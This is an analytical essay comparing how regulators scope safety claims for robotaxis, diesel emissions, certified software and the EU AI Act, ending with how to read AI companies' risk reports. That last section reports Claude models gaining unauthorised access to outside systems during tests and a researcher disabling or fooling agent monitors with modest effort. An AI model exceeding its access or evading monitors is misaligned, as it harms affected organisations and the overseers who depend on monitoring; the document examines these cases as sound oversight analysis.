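NHTSA took much closer control of one company's domain this summer. On 30 July 2026 it gave Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, permission to run a commercial service with vehicles that have no steering wheel or pedals. Existing safety standards assume that a vehicle has such controls, so Zoox needed an exemption. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the conditions:

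- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- Zoox must report monthly on events such as lane departures and occasions when the automated system disengaged.
- Zoox must tell the agency about major software and hardware releases.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the permission, and can order every vehicle to stop operating if it sees an imminent risk.

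Zoox starts with an initial authorisation and can ask NHTSA to widen it as the technology develops. This resembles the gradual approach suggested earlier for the invoice agent, except that the regulator decides when the evidence is good enough. How well it works will depend on the wording of the conditions, since "adverse weather" is as vague as "fair weather" unless the authorisation defines it with numerical limits.

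NHTSA can attach conditions only because Zoox's vehicles do not meet the usual standards and need an exemption. If Zoox had fitted a steering wheel and pedals and met every other standard, it could have certified the vehicles itself. How strictly the federal government controls a vehicle therefore depends on its equipment, even if the roads, the weather and the driving software are the same.

California regulates driverless cars regardless of their equipment. A manufacturer that wants to deploy them must specify the operational design domain in its application to the Department of Motor Vehicles and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The department must approve the permit and any later expansion of the domain. It can also suspend a permit, as it did with Cruise. Suspension is a serious penalty for a robotaxi company, which loses its income in the state until the department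 is satisfied.

California's permits do not cover Level 2 systems, because the driver remains in charge. The permits' future is also uncertain. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from banning the sale of an automated vehicle that has a safety case, but states would keep control of traffic laws, registration and congestion. If the bill passed, a court might have to decide whether refusing a permit to operate amounts to a ban.

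### The United Nations rules

The UN forum adopted two regulations for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One is a global technical regulation under an agreement that includes the United States and China. The other is a companion UN Regulation, which the United Nations will treat as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

Under both, the manufacturer describes the ODD. It must also have an audited safety management system, monitor its vehicles after release and show that they drive at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News reported. Using a competent driver as the standard, rather than an average one, partly addresses the objection to comparing robotaxis with drunk and distracted people, but somebody has to decide what a competent driver would have done. Japan's representative said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management,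 safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which collects the drafts and meeting reports.

Under the UN Regulation, a national authority examines this evidence and approves the vehicle before sale, and other countries accept that approval. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether the authorities that accept an approval need the same expertise as the one that grants it, and Britain replied that they do not. How well an ODD is checked could therefore depend on which country the manufacturer applies to.

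The global technical regulation has less immediate force. Each country is expected to start its own process of adopting the text, and to explain in writing if it decides it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. Sidley expects the text to influence American regulators anyway, and manufacturers may follow it voluntarily so they can use one safety case in several markets.

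Under draft guidance on the UN rules, a manufacturer expanding into a new area may not need to change the ODD if the area falls within it and the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. If the area's traffic laws or driving behaviour differ from those the manufacturer has already shown its system can follow, it must amend its safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026).

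This is sensible for a company that moves from one suburb to a similar one nearby. But it makes the wording of the ODD more important, because a company that describes its domain less precisely has less paperwork. A company that writes "urban roads up to 50 km/h" could enter many cities without changing its ODD, while one that lists its streets by name would have to revise it for each new district.

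The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who defines the domain | Who approves it | Who may widen it | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US federal law, for vehicles that meet existing standards | Manufacturer | Nobody | Manufacturer | Recall, if there is a safety defect |
| Stay in Your Lane Act (bill) | Manufacturer, in a public declaration | Nobody | Manufacturer | Civil penalties for operating outside it |
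| SELF DRIVE Act (bill, Levels 3–5) | Manufacturer, in a safety case | Nobody in advance, but NHTSA can demand the safety case | Manufacturer, with a revised safety case | Civil penalties |
| BUILD America 250 Act (bill, trucks) | Manufacturer, within some limits set by Congress | The Transportation Secretary receives the evidence | Manufacturer, with new evidence | Manufacturer keeps the driver's duties after an undetected exit |
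| Zoox exemption | NHTSA sets conditions on Zoox's service | NHTSA | NHTSA, at Zoox's request | Suspension, revocation or an order to stop |
| California deployment permit | Manufacturer, in its application | State motor vehicle department | The department, at the manufacturer's request | Suspension or loss of the permit |
| UN Regulation (not yet in force) | Manufacturer | National approval authority | Manufacturer for similar areas, otherwise with an amended safety case | Withdrawal of approval |

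### The temptation to declare every road

A law that penalises a manufacturer when its cars leave their declared domain gives it a reason to declare a large one. Suppose a manufacturer has tested its system only on motorways. If it declares "motorways", it has to build a detector for when a car leaves them, keep its maps up to date and pay a penalty whenever the detector misses one. If it declares "all public roads", its cars will rarely leave the domain, so it avoids most of this legal risk even though it hasn't tested the system on other roads.

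A simple model shows how large the problem could be. Let n be the number of times a year that cars leave the narrow domain, f the fine each time, and s the yearly cost of enforcement and lost sales. Let q be the chance that the regulator proves a wide declaration unjustified, and F the penalty if it does. A company that considers only money will choose the narrow domain if:

> q · F > n · f + s

Suppose outdated maps cause 200 exits a year, each fined $10,000, and the narrow domain costs another $20 million in enforcement and lost sales. Declaring the narrow domain then costs $22 million. If the regulator has a 10% chance of proving that a developer declared too wide a domain, the penalty must exceed $220 million to deter it. Raising the fine for each exit increases the penalty needed, because it makes the narrow declaration more expensive without changing the cost of the wide one.

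The Stay in Your Lane Act may offer an answer, because it defines an ODD as conditions under which the system is designed to function safely, and "safely" as "presenting no more than an inconsequential risk". NHTSA could argue that a road where the system poses a larger risk is outside the ODD, even if the manufacturer declared it inside. The company would then face a penalty if a car drove itself there.

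A manufacturer would reply that the bill lets it define the conditions, and that "designed to" refers to its intentions. Even if NHTSA won that argument, it would have to show what "inconsequential" means, and the bill gives no rate, unit or comparison. A car with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, driven 12,000 miles a year, has about a 0.8% chance of an injury crash each year. Its owner might call that inconsequential, but a regulator might disagree, because a million such cars would have about 8,000 injury crashes a year.

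American vehicle law already uses the word for defects so minor that the manufacturer does not have to recall the vehicle. If courts gave it the same meaning here, probably no system could lawfully drive anywhere. A looser meaning could allow a domain of "all public roads".

The bill also does not specify whether the risk of a Level 2 system should be measured with an attentive driver or an ordinary one. Tesla could therefore declare every road part of its system's domain and argue that the risk is inconsequential as long as the driver supervises. That would make its earlier reply to the NTSB a formal declaration, and the bill would have little effect on Tesla, whose conduct best illustrates the need for it.

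The test is also partly circular, like the definition of an ODD as the domain in which a vehicle "can operate safely". The bill would work better if it kept the declared conditions separate from the proof of safety.

Publication would help somewhat. A company that declared all roads safe would find it harder to tell a jury that the driver had used the system in the wrong place. Journalists and competitors could also compare the declaration with the company's tests and advertisements. But the NTSB's findings suggest that declarations achieve little if nobody checks them. A shuttle operator in Las Vegas told NHTSA that trained attendants would be in a position to take control of its vehicle. The vehicle had a minor crash on its first day, and the NTSB found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller. The board also found that developers in a voluntary federal reporting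 scheme mostly ignored its guidelines because NHTSA did not evaluate their submissions. Mandatory declarations should at least be more complete, but the bill does not require anyone to evaluate them either.

The "inconsequential risk" test therefore gives NHTSA an argument against an overly wide declaration, but probably not one that would reliably win. Adding the safety case from the SELF DRIVE Act would strengthen that argument, because a manufacturer that declared all roads as its domain would then need evidence about all roads. NHTSA would also need the power to reject a declaration that goes beyond the evidence, as California's motor vehicle department can when it decides on a permit.

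The truck bill avoids much of the problem by making the manufacturer responsible both inside and outside the declared domain. A company gains nothing by declaring a wide domain, because it is responsible for how the truck drives within it. It also gains nothing by declaring a narrow domain and letting the truck leave it unnoticed. This approach is harder to apply to Level 2 cars, because a human driver shares the task and the manufacturer can always argue that the driver should have intervened.

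## How regulators of other products limit the maker's choice of conditions

A manufacturer of automated cars may be tempted to declare too wide a domain. Makers of diesel cars were tempted to choose too narrow a range of conditions, because a car could pass its approval test even if its pollution controls worked fully only in mild weather. Software vendors and AI companies also set the conditions under which their own claims hold, and regulators have tried several ways to limit that choice.

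### Diesel cars that ran clean in mild weather

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which pollute the air. Many engines reduce them with a valve that sends some of the exhaust back into the engine. Deposits can block the valve if the air is too cold or too hot, so manufacturers programmed the engine software to recirculate less exhaust outside a certain temperature range. Lawyers call this range a "thermal window".

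The main ruling on these windows is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GSMB Invest* (2022), case C-128/20. GSMB Invest, a company that had bought a Volkswagen Caddy in 2011, sued the dealer. It complained that after Volkswagen updated the engine software in 2017, the exhaust cleaning worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. Outside that range, exhaust gas recirculation fell gradually to zero and NOx emissions rose above the legal limit.

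EU law bans "defeat devices", which sense something such as temperature or speed and weaken a vehicle's emission controls under conditions that drivers can expect in "normal vehicle operation and use". In one case, a car dealer argued, in essence, that "normal" meant the conditions of the approval test, a fixed driving cycle in a laboratory. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that it meant real driving conditions that are usual in the EU. Everyone agreed that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres were usual, so the software, which weakened the controls in those conditions, was a defeat device.

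The window covered the test conditions, so a car could pass the test and then exceed the limit on an ordinary autumn day. The Court held that this would defeat the purpose of the law. The manufacturer could no longer decide which weather counted as normal, though it could still choose how its engine worked.

The law allows a defeat device if the engine needs it for protection and safe operation. The Court interpreted this exception narrowly:

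- The device must prevent an immediate risk of damage that would make the car dangerous to drive. Gradual clogging and ageing do not count.
- No other technical solution may have existed when the authority approved the car. High research or maintenance costs are not an excuse.
- The exception can never cover a device that operates for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Court took the same view of thermal windows in two other cases it decided with this one, C-134/20 and C-145/20.

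The "most of the year" test is open to argument. The dealer said the software measured air entering the engine, which is about 5 °C warmer than the air outside, so recirculation began to fall at an outside temperature of 10 °C and reached zero at −5 °C. By that account, the car would recirculate only a third of the usual amount at freezing point. The average temperature in Germany is 10.4 °C, so a window that starts at 15 °C would restrict the controls for most of the year, while one that starts at 10 °C might do so for slightly less than half. The Court left such facts to the national court. Volkswagen also said its windows started at 10 °C, and claimed the ruling confirmed its position, according to Insurance Journal's *VW Sees EU Top Court Ruling Against Its Emissions Software as Confirmation* (2022).

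The ruling also came 11 years after the sale. The dealer said that all manufacturers used such windows in diesels of that generation (Euro 5), and that the German approval authority had accepted this one. The problem was probably widespread. ICCT, a research group on clean transport, reviewed 1,400 tests that government authorities had run under controlled conditions. In 85% of the tests on Euro 5 cars, NOx emissions exceeded a level that ICCT considers a sign of a likely defeat device. A legal definition of "normal use" did little good while the authorities tested only in a laboratory.

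### Testing on real roads

Since September 2017, new models sold in the EU have also had to pass a "real driving emissions" test. A tester attaches portable measuring equipment to the car and drives it on public roads. The regulator sets the range of conditions, which Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues (2019), in *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions*, list in detail:

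| Condition | Full emission control in the disputed Volkswagen | Road test, moderate conditions | Road test, extended conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside temperature | 15 to 33 °C | 0 to 30 °C | −7 to 0 °C and 30 to 35 °C |
| Altitude | Below 1,000 m | Up to 700 m | 700 to 1,300 m |

The drive takes 90 to 120 minutes and covers town streets, country roads and motorways in roughly equal shares. Because the weather, route and traffic vary between tests, a manufacturer can't tune its software to a single known cycle.

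*Real Driving Emissions testing* (Joint Research Centre, 2023) reports road tests of 117 cars by European Commission scientists. Most of the diesels approved before the new test emitted far more NOx than the laboratory limits of 180 mg/km (Euro 5) and 80 mg/km (Euro 6), and some emitted several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new test met its NOx limits. If those cars were a random sample, this result would rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. The scientists chose models partly by sales and technology, so the 3% figure is only a guide.

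The regulator also loosened the limit to allow for measurement error. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 mg/km for a diesel. The multiple fell to 1.43 (114 mg/km) and then to 1.1 (88 mg/km) in 2023. The looser limits gave manufacturers time to adapt, but they also let some fairly dirty cars pass. The campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe points to a Ford Focus that emitted 119 mg/km in a valid road test, which passed under the first multiple but would have failed under the second.

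The regulator's range of test conditions is also limited. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017), a drive that goes outside the extended conditions is invalid, so a test at −10 °C would not count. Transport & Environment (2023), another campaign group, noted that the proposal for the next standard, Euro 7, allowed only one extended condition at a time. A car towing a trailer at altitude in severe cold would therefore fall outside the test, even if each condition alone was allowed.

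Testing more conditions does not help with a harm that the rules leave out. Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues drove 19 cars both inside and outside the regulator's limits, and carbon monoxide emissions were up to 7.5 times higher in the more dynamic drives, which still obeyed Italian traffic law. The regulator's road test measured carbon monoxide but had no limit for it. The regulator had taken over choosing the conditions, E, but still had to decide which harms to include in H.

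The EU also wanted manufacturers to disclose their exceptions. The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/xxx* required them to document every "auxiliary emission strategy", meaning software that changes the emission controls under particular conditions. They also had to declare that the car contained no defeat device outside the legal exceptions. An approval authority with that list can ask about a thermal window before the car goes on sale.

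### The security certificate for Windows 2000

Buyers of secure software have a similar problem with assumptions about users. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, the vendor writes a "security target". This document identifies the product, the threats it should resist, its security functions and the assumptions about where and how customers will use it. An outside laboratory then checks the product against the document.

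The certificate includes an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product. This level therefore resembles c, the confidence in a safety claim. A higher level gives buyers more reason to believe that the product meets its security target, but it does not make the target more demanding.

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4 after a three-year process, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). Microsoft's chief technical officer said he did not expect any commercial product to go higher.

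Microsoft had based the evaluation on the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP). A protection profile is a standard set of requirements and assumptions for one type of product. CAPP assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. A company that connected its Windows server to the internet was using it outside those conditions, because strangers could now attack it deliberately. The certificate was still accurate, but it gave that company little information about its main risk.

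Critics objected that Windows 2000 had received an impressive grade for a modest claim. According to one critique, summarised in Slashdot's *Justifying the Common Criteria Security Evaluation* (2002), buyers could have reasonably strong confidence that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, complained of "grade inflation". By its own description, CAPP was suitable for a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro thought that this word overstated the protection, and that it did so because the people behind the standard feared vendors would see real assurance as impossibly difficult.

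Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) gave a milder reading, calling Windows 2000 "securable" instead of secure. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* describes guides that helped administrators and users run the system as the security target required. Because customers can follow such guides, they are a fair defence of the "well-managed" assumption, but they don't support the "non-hostile" one, since an administrator cannot control an attacker's intentions.

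The American certification body, the National Information Assurance Partnership, later began requiring vendors to follow an approved protection profile with "exact conformance". The vendor must include all of the profile's mandatory requirements and may not add its own. Buyers can then compare two certified products of the same type, since both meet the same mandatory requirements.

Exact conformance would not have removed the assumption of friendly users in the Windows case, because that assumption was part of CAPP, which was already a shared profile. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) raised the same assumptions again when Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 received their certificates three years later. A shared profile stops one vendor from quietly choosing easier conditions than its competitors, but every product that uses the profile inherits any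 unrealistic assumptions in it. The people who write profiles therefore need a rule like the diesel one, to stop them from assuming away a threat that customers normally face.

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for AI systems to those it classes as "high-risk". The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans. The classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which the provider, usually the developer, states. A provider could therefore try to avoid the duties by stating a narrow purpose, much as a carmaker could try to meet an emission limit by having its emission controls work fully only in a narrow range of temperatures.

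The Act makes this harder because the intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider gives in its technical documentation, sales materials and public statements, as well as in the instruction manual. If a developer describes narrow conditions in its safety file and wide ones in its brochure, the intended purpose includes both.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explain how the Commission would apply this to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's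 materials.

Suppose a company sells a general assistant whose terms forbid its use in hiring, but its website shows the assistant ranking job applicants. Under the draft, the ban would not keep the assistant out of the high-risk class. If the company removed the demonstration and excluded hiring everywhere, it would have a much better case.

A customer might then use the assistant to rank applicants anyway. Under Article 25 of the Act, a party that changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties. So can a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use and so defines its intended purpose. The draft guidelines limit how far a provider can rely on that argument, because broad marketing can make the provider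 responsible before any customer has chosen a use.

The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. If recruiters in a hurry are likely to give a screening tool scanned applications that it reads badly, the provider can't dismiss the resulting errors as out of scope.

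Article 9's duty to study foreseeable misuse applies only to high-risk systems, so a provider that successfully excludes every high-risk use escapes it, even if some customers will probably ignore the exclusion. Providers also classify their own systems. National authorities supervise these classifications, but they can review a doubtful one only if they notice it.

Nobody can yet say how well these remedies work. The main high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them:

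- Rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring and credit, will apply from 2 December 2027.
- Rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover will apply from 2 August 2028.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments only gave more time. The guidelines are not binding either, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

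### Applying the remedies to an AI agent

The diesel ruling suggests a floor of normal use, a minimum set of ordinary conditions that the maker may not exclude from its claim. This floor needs some adjustment for a system that can abstain, because a diesel car keeps driving with weaker emission controls when the temperature falls to 5 °C instead of stopping. The invoice agent similarly keeps processing unusual invoices if nothing enforces its limit.

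For the agent, a sensible floor would cover every ordinary kind of case it handles in practice. For any kind of invoice that makes up at least 5% of the customer's usual volume, the customer could require the developer either to include it in the safety claim or to show that the agent reliably hands it to a clerk. Each of the three unusual kinds in the earlier example makes up 10%, so the developer could not let the agent process any of them without a safety claim that covers it. The floor should not force the agent to act on invoices it handles badly.

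The customer might also want the claim to cover a minimum share of ordinary work. The Court would not accept an exception that applied for most of the year, and a claim that excludes more than half of ordinary work would be the equivalent. Such a claim might still be useful, but the developer should not describe it as a claim about normal use.

A common template would help customers compare agents if someone other than the vendors checked its assumptions against actual use. A template that assumed every supplier was honest would repeat the mistake in CAPP, because companies receive forged invoices in normal business.

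The developer should also be responsible for departures from the domain that it can foresee. Clerks will sometimes give the agent a scanned invoice or overlook a warning, so the developer should test what happens and include the resulting harm in its figures. A customer who instead uses the agent to decide who gets loans has chosen a new purpose and should have to produce the evidence for it. The proposed American rules for driverless trucks would similarly keep the manufacturer responsible when a truck fails to detect that it has left its domain.

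### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Diesel regulators could enforce a legal limit set in milligrams per kilometre, and a portable instrument could measure emissions on any road. No comparable limit exists for most harms from AI agents, and assessors may disagree about whether a particular action was harmful. A regulator that defined normal use for an agent would still have to choose H and r.

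Weather and roads also change slowly, so regulators can describe normal driving for years ahead, whereas people find new uses for AI agents within weeks. The Joint Research Centre began to study road tests to supplement laboratory tests in 2007, a decade before road tests became compulsory, and the regulator was still tightening the limits in 2023. Windows 2000 received its certificate a year after its successor, Windows XP, went on sale. AI developers replace models and edit prompts much faster than these processes moved, so a floor of normal use for agents would need frequent revision, perhaps based on samples of recent use.

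Weather takes a product outside a thermal window by chance, but people deliberately try to push AI models outside their scope. Security certification is therefore a closer comparison, and the weakest part of the Windows certificate was its assumption about attackers. Foreseeability is also a less helpful limit for a general-purpose model. A carmaker can list the common ways people misuse a car, but an AI developer with millions of users trying different requests can foresee almost any misuse in general terms without being able to test for all of it. Regulators would probably have to set priorities by severity and frequency.

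Outsiders can also check cars more easily than AI models. The Commission's scientists can attach their equipment to a car already in use, drive it and discover, without the manufacturer's help, that its emissions rise in the cold. An assessor can test a public AI model in a similar way, but may not be able to see how customers use it, which internal tests it failed or whether the developer has changed it since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in November which warned that the most demanding duties under Europe's rules for frontier AI depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including companies' evaluation results and their use of computing power.

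## Reading the scope of AI companies' risk reports

AI companies describe the dangers of their own models most fully in risk reports and safety frameworks. A rating such as "very low risk" means little until the reader knows its scope, which comes from five questions:

1. Which models does the claim cover?
2. What date does it describe?
3. Does it cover public use, the company's own internal use or both?
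4. Which harms does it count?
5. What event ends it?

The last question matters more for AI than for a campus shuttle, because AI companies replace their models every few months.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published three of the documents compared below. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. The other two are the February and August 2026 editions of Anthropic's regular *Risk Report*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is a standing policy on how the company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

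| Document | Models | Date | Use | Harms | What ends or replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Mainly Opus 4, plus similar later models | Summer 2025 | Public and internal | Sabotage by the model | A model outside its scope |
| Anthropic, February | All, but mainly Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Public and internal | Sabotage, automated research, two kinds of chemical and biological threat | A new report, expected in 3 to 6 months |
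| Anthropic, August | Mainly Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | 15 July 2026 | Public and internal | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | The next report |
| OpenAI's framework | Its most advanced models | None | Public, and internal for some risks | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Conditions that OpenAI records with each decision |
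| METR's report | The most capable internal models that four companies shared | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Internal | AI agents running without permission | A repeat, tentatively in late 2026 |

### Which models

Anthropic's pilot report extended its conclusion to future models within a specified "scope of applicability". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) refers to "similar future models", so whether the conclusion covered a new model depended on how closely that model resembled Opus 4.

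METR agreed that the risk would be low for any model within that scope. It also checked whether one later model, Opus 4.1, fell within it and concluded that it did. That check relied on confidential details about how the two models differed. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold these details, but readers can't repeat the check without them.

Newer models also quickly become less similar to the one a report assessed. One of the pilot's three main arguments was that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 could do many kinds of work that would occupy a human specialist for hours, although it still made mistakes. A developer that wants to cover "similar" models should therefore state a measurable limit, such as the longest task a model can complete reliably.

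Elsewhere in the pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and METR replied that Anthropic should say how complex, perhaps by giving the length of the task. METR also thought that very expensive supporting software might let Opus 4 do hour-long programming tasks reliably. It did not think this would make the model dangerous, but because such software could change what a model can do, the scope has to specify the software as well as the model's name.

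The February report covered all of Anthropic's models, including those it ran only internally. But the argument in its section on automated research (the danger that AI could speed up science and technology faster than society can manage) covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. According to a footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this excludes a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. By the time METR published its review in May, the section's "very low" rating no longer applied to the strongest Claude model.

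In a separate document from April, apparently written for Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed the risk from misalignment, which means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. A reader therefore needed two documents to find the rating for each danger.

The August report went further by covering Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz's critical reading, *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company that assessed models only at public release would not have had to assess Model 2.

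### Which date

Anthropic published the August report on 14 August, but it describes the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic released the Opus 5 model after that date, so the report's ratings do not cover it.

Readers rely on a report until the next one appears, so a month's delay in publishing can leave them with information that is much more than a month old. Suppose a company describes its models as of 1 January, publishes the report on 1 February and publishes its next report on 1 August. In late July, readers are relying on information that is almost seven months old. If the company introduces a stronger model every two months, starting on 1 March, the report covers its strongest model for only one of the six months in which it is the latest report. Publishing every three months would not raise that share over the same six months, because the next report would describe the models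 of 1 April and come out on 1 May, the day another stronger model arrived.

A claim also needs to include the date when the company stopped looking for evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of what its models had done. That search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

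The fourth incident therefore happened before the February report, which focused on Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not know about it when writing the report. The company later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. That result makes another undiscovered incident of this severity less likely, and shows how much a claim based on "no known incidents" depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked.

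### Which deployments

Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and the models may help write code, run experiments and train their successors. The dangers a safety claim covers therefore depend on whether it applies to public use, internal use or both.

OpenAI applies its framework to models it has deployed externally. It also applies it "in some cases" to internal models, for risks that result from circumventing oversight. An internal model that might evade its monitors could fall within that scope, but it is less clear that the framework would cover the same model if an employee misused it to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote this framework to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It says its separate Preparedness Framework reflects internal practices that may go further, so an assessor would have to read both.

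Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic chooses to cover internal use in its risk reports, so the dispute is over what it should be required to do.

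Some uses of a model can also fall outside both "public" and "internal" use. The February report listed filters that block help with biological weapons among the protections for Anthropic's stronger models. Those filters did not run on some use by contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in August. The February rating for that danger, "very low but not negligible", therefore relied partly on a protection missing from millions of conversations. An assessor should ask for a list of every group that uses a model and confirmation that each protection works for each group.

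Some safety claims hold only for certain internal uses. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. This conclusion depends on the monitors being able to read a model's reasoning, so a safety claim that relies on it should state which internal uses give them that access.

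### Which harms

Two companies can both report low catastrophic risk while counting different kinds of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework includes large cyberattacks as a separate category, but Anthropic's August report does not. Mowshowitz calls this odd, though he acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If a model helped criminals defraud 20,000 people of $100,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to $1 billion. OpenAI might still count the frauds as severe harm, but its written definition leaves this unclear.

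A company can also change what a rating covers from one report to the next. In February, Anthropic's definition of sabotage included damage a model does "inadvertently" as well as damage it does in pursuit of dangerous goals. By August, Anthropic had renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and Mowshowitz notes that the new category excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Axios reported that Anthropic raised its rating for this category from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

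The two ratings measure different things because the new definition counts fewer kinds of harm. The rating under the old definition would have been at least as high. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a security blog, reports a second increase, in the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after Anthropic discovered the gap in its filters.

The ratings are also words without numbers, so they lack the rate r and the confidence c of a complete safety claim. METR agreed with several "very low" ratings, but two organisations can agree on that phrase while one means one chance in a thousand and the other means one in a million. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged a related limit by calling the pilot a "risk report" and not a "safety case", because it described the existing risk without arguing that Anthropic had reduced it to a level fixed in advance.

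The February report clarifies what each rating is compared with. It considers both the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose and the risk if every company had similar models and practices. The added risk can be tiny even when the second risk is large, because a company adds little by itself when its competitors' models are already as dangerous. Readers therefore need to know which risk a rating describes.

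### What ends the claim

It is sometimes easy to tell when a risk report no longer applies, such as when the developer releases a model outside the stated scope. In other cases, it depends on the developer's judgement. OpenAI says it records, for each model it approves, the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold. This is close to what an assessor needs, provided that someone outside the company can see the list and tell when a condition has occurred. The conditions therefore need to be specific, such as "a new model completes tasks twice as long" rather than "capabilities increase significantly".

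Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company has to revisit its earlier reasoning. But the August report updated two of the thresholds, for automated research and for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz found the new wording on research harder to parse but acceptable, and thought the new wording on weapons was too narrow. He expects AI companies to modify a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

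*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, points out that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time. This flexibility is useful because a threshold written before anyone has seen a model may measure the wrong thing. But it also allows a developer to change the domain of its safety claims to fit test results it has already seen. If a developer changes a threshold and reports in the same document that no model crossed it, it should also say whether any model would have crossed the old one.

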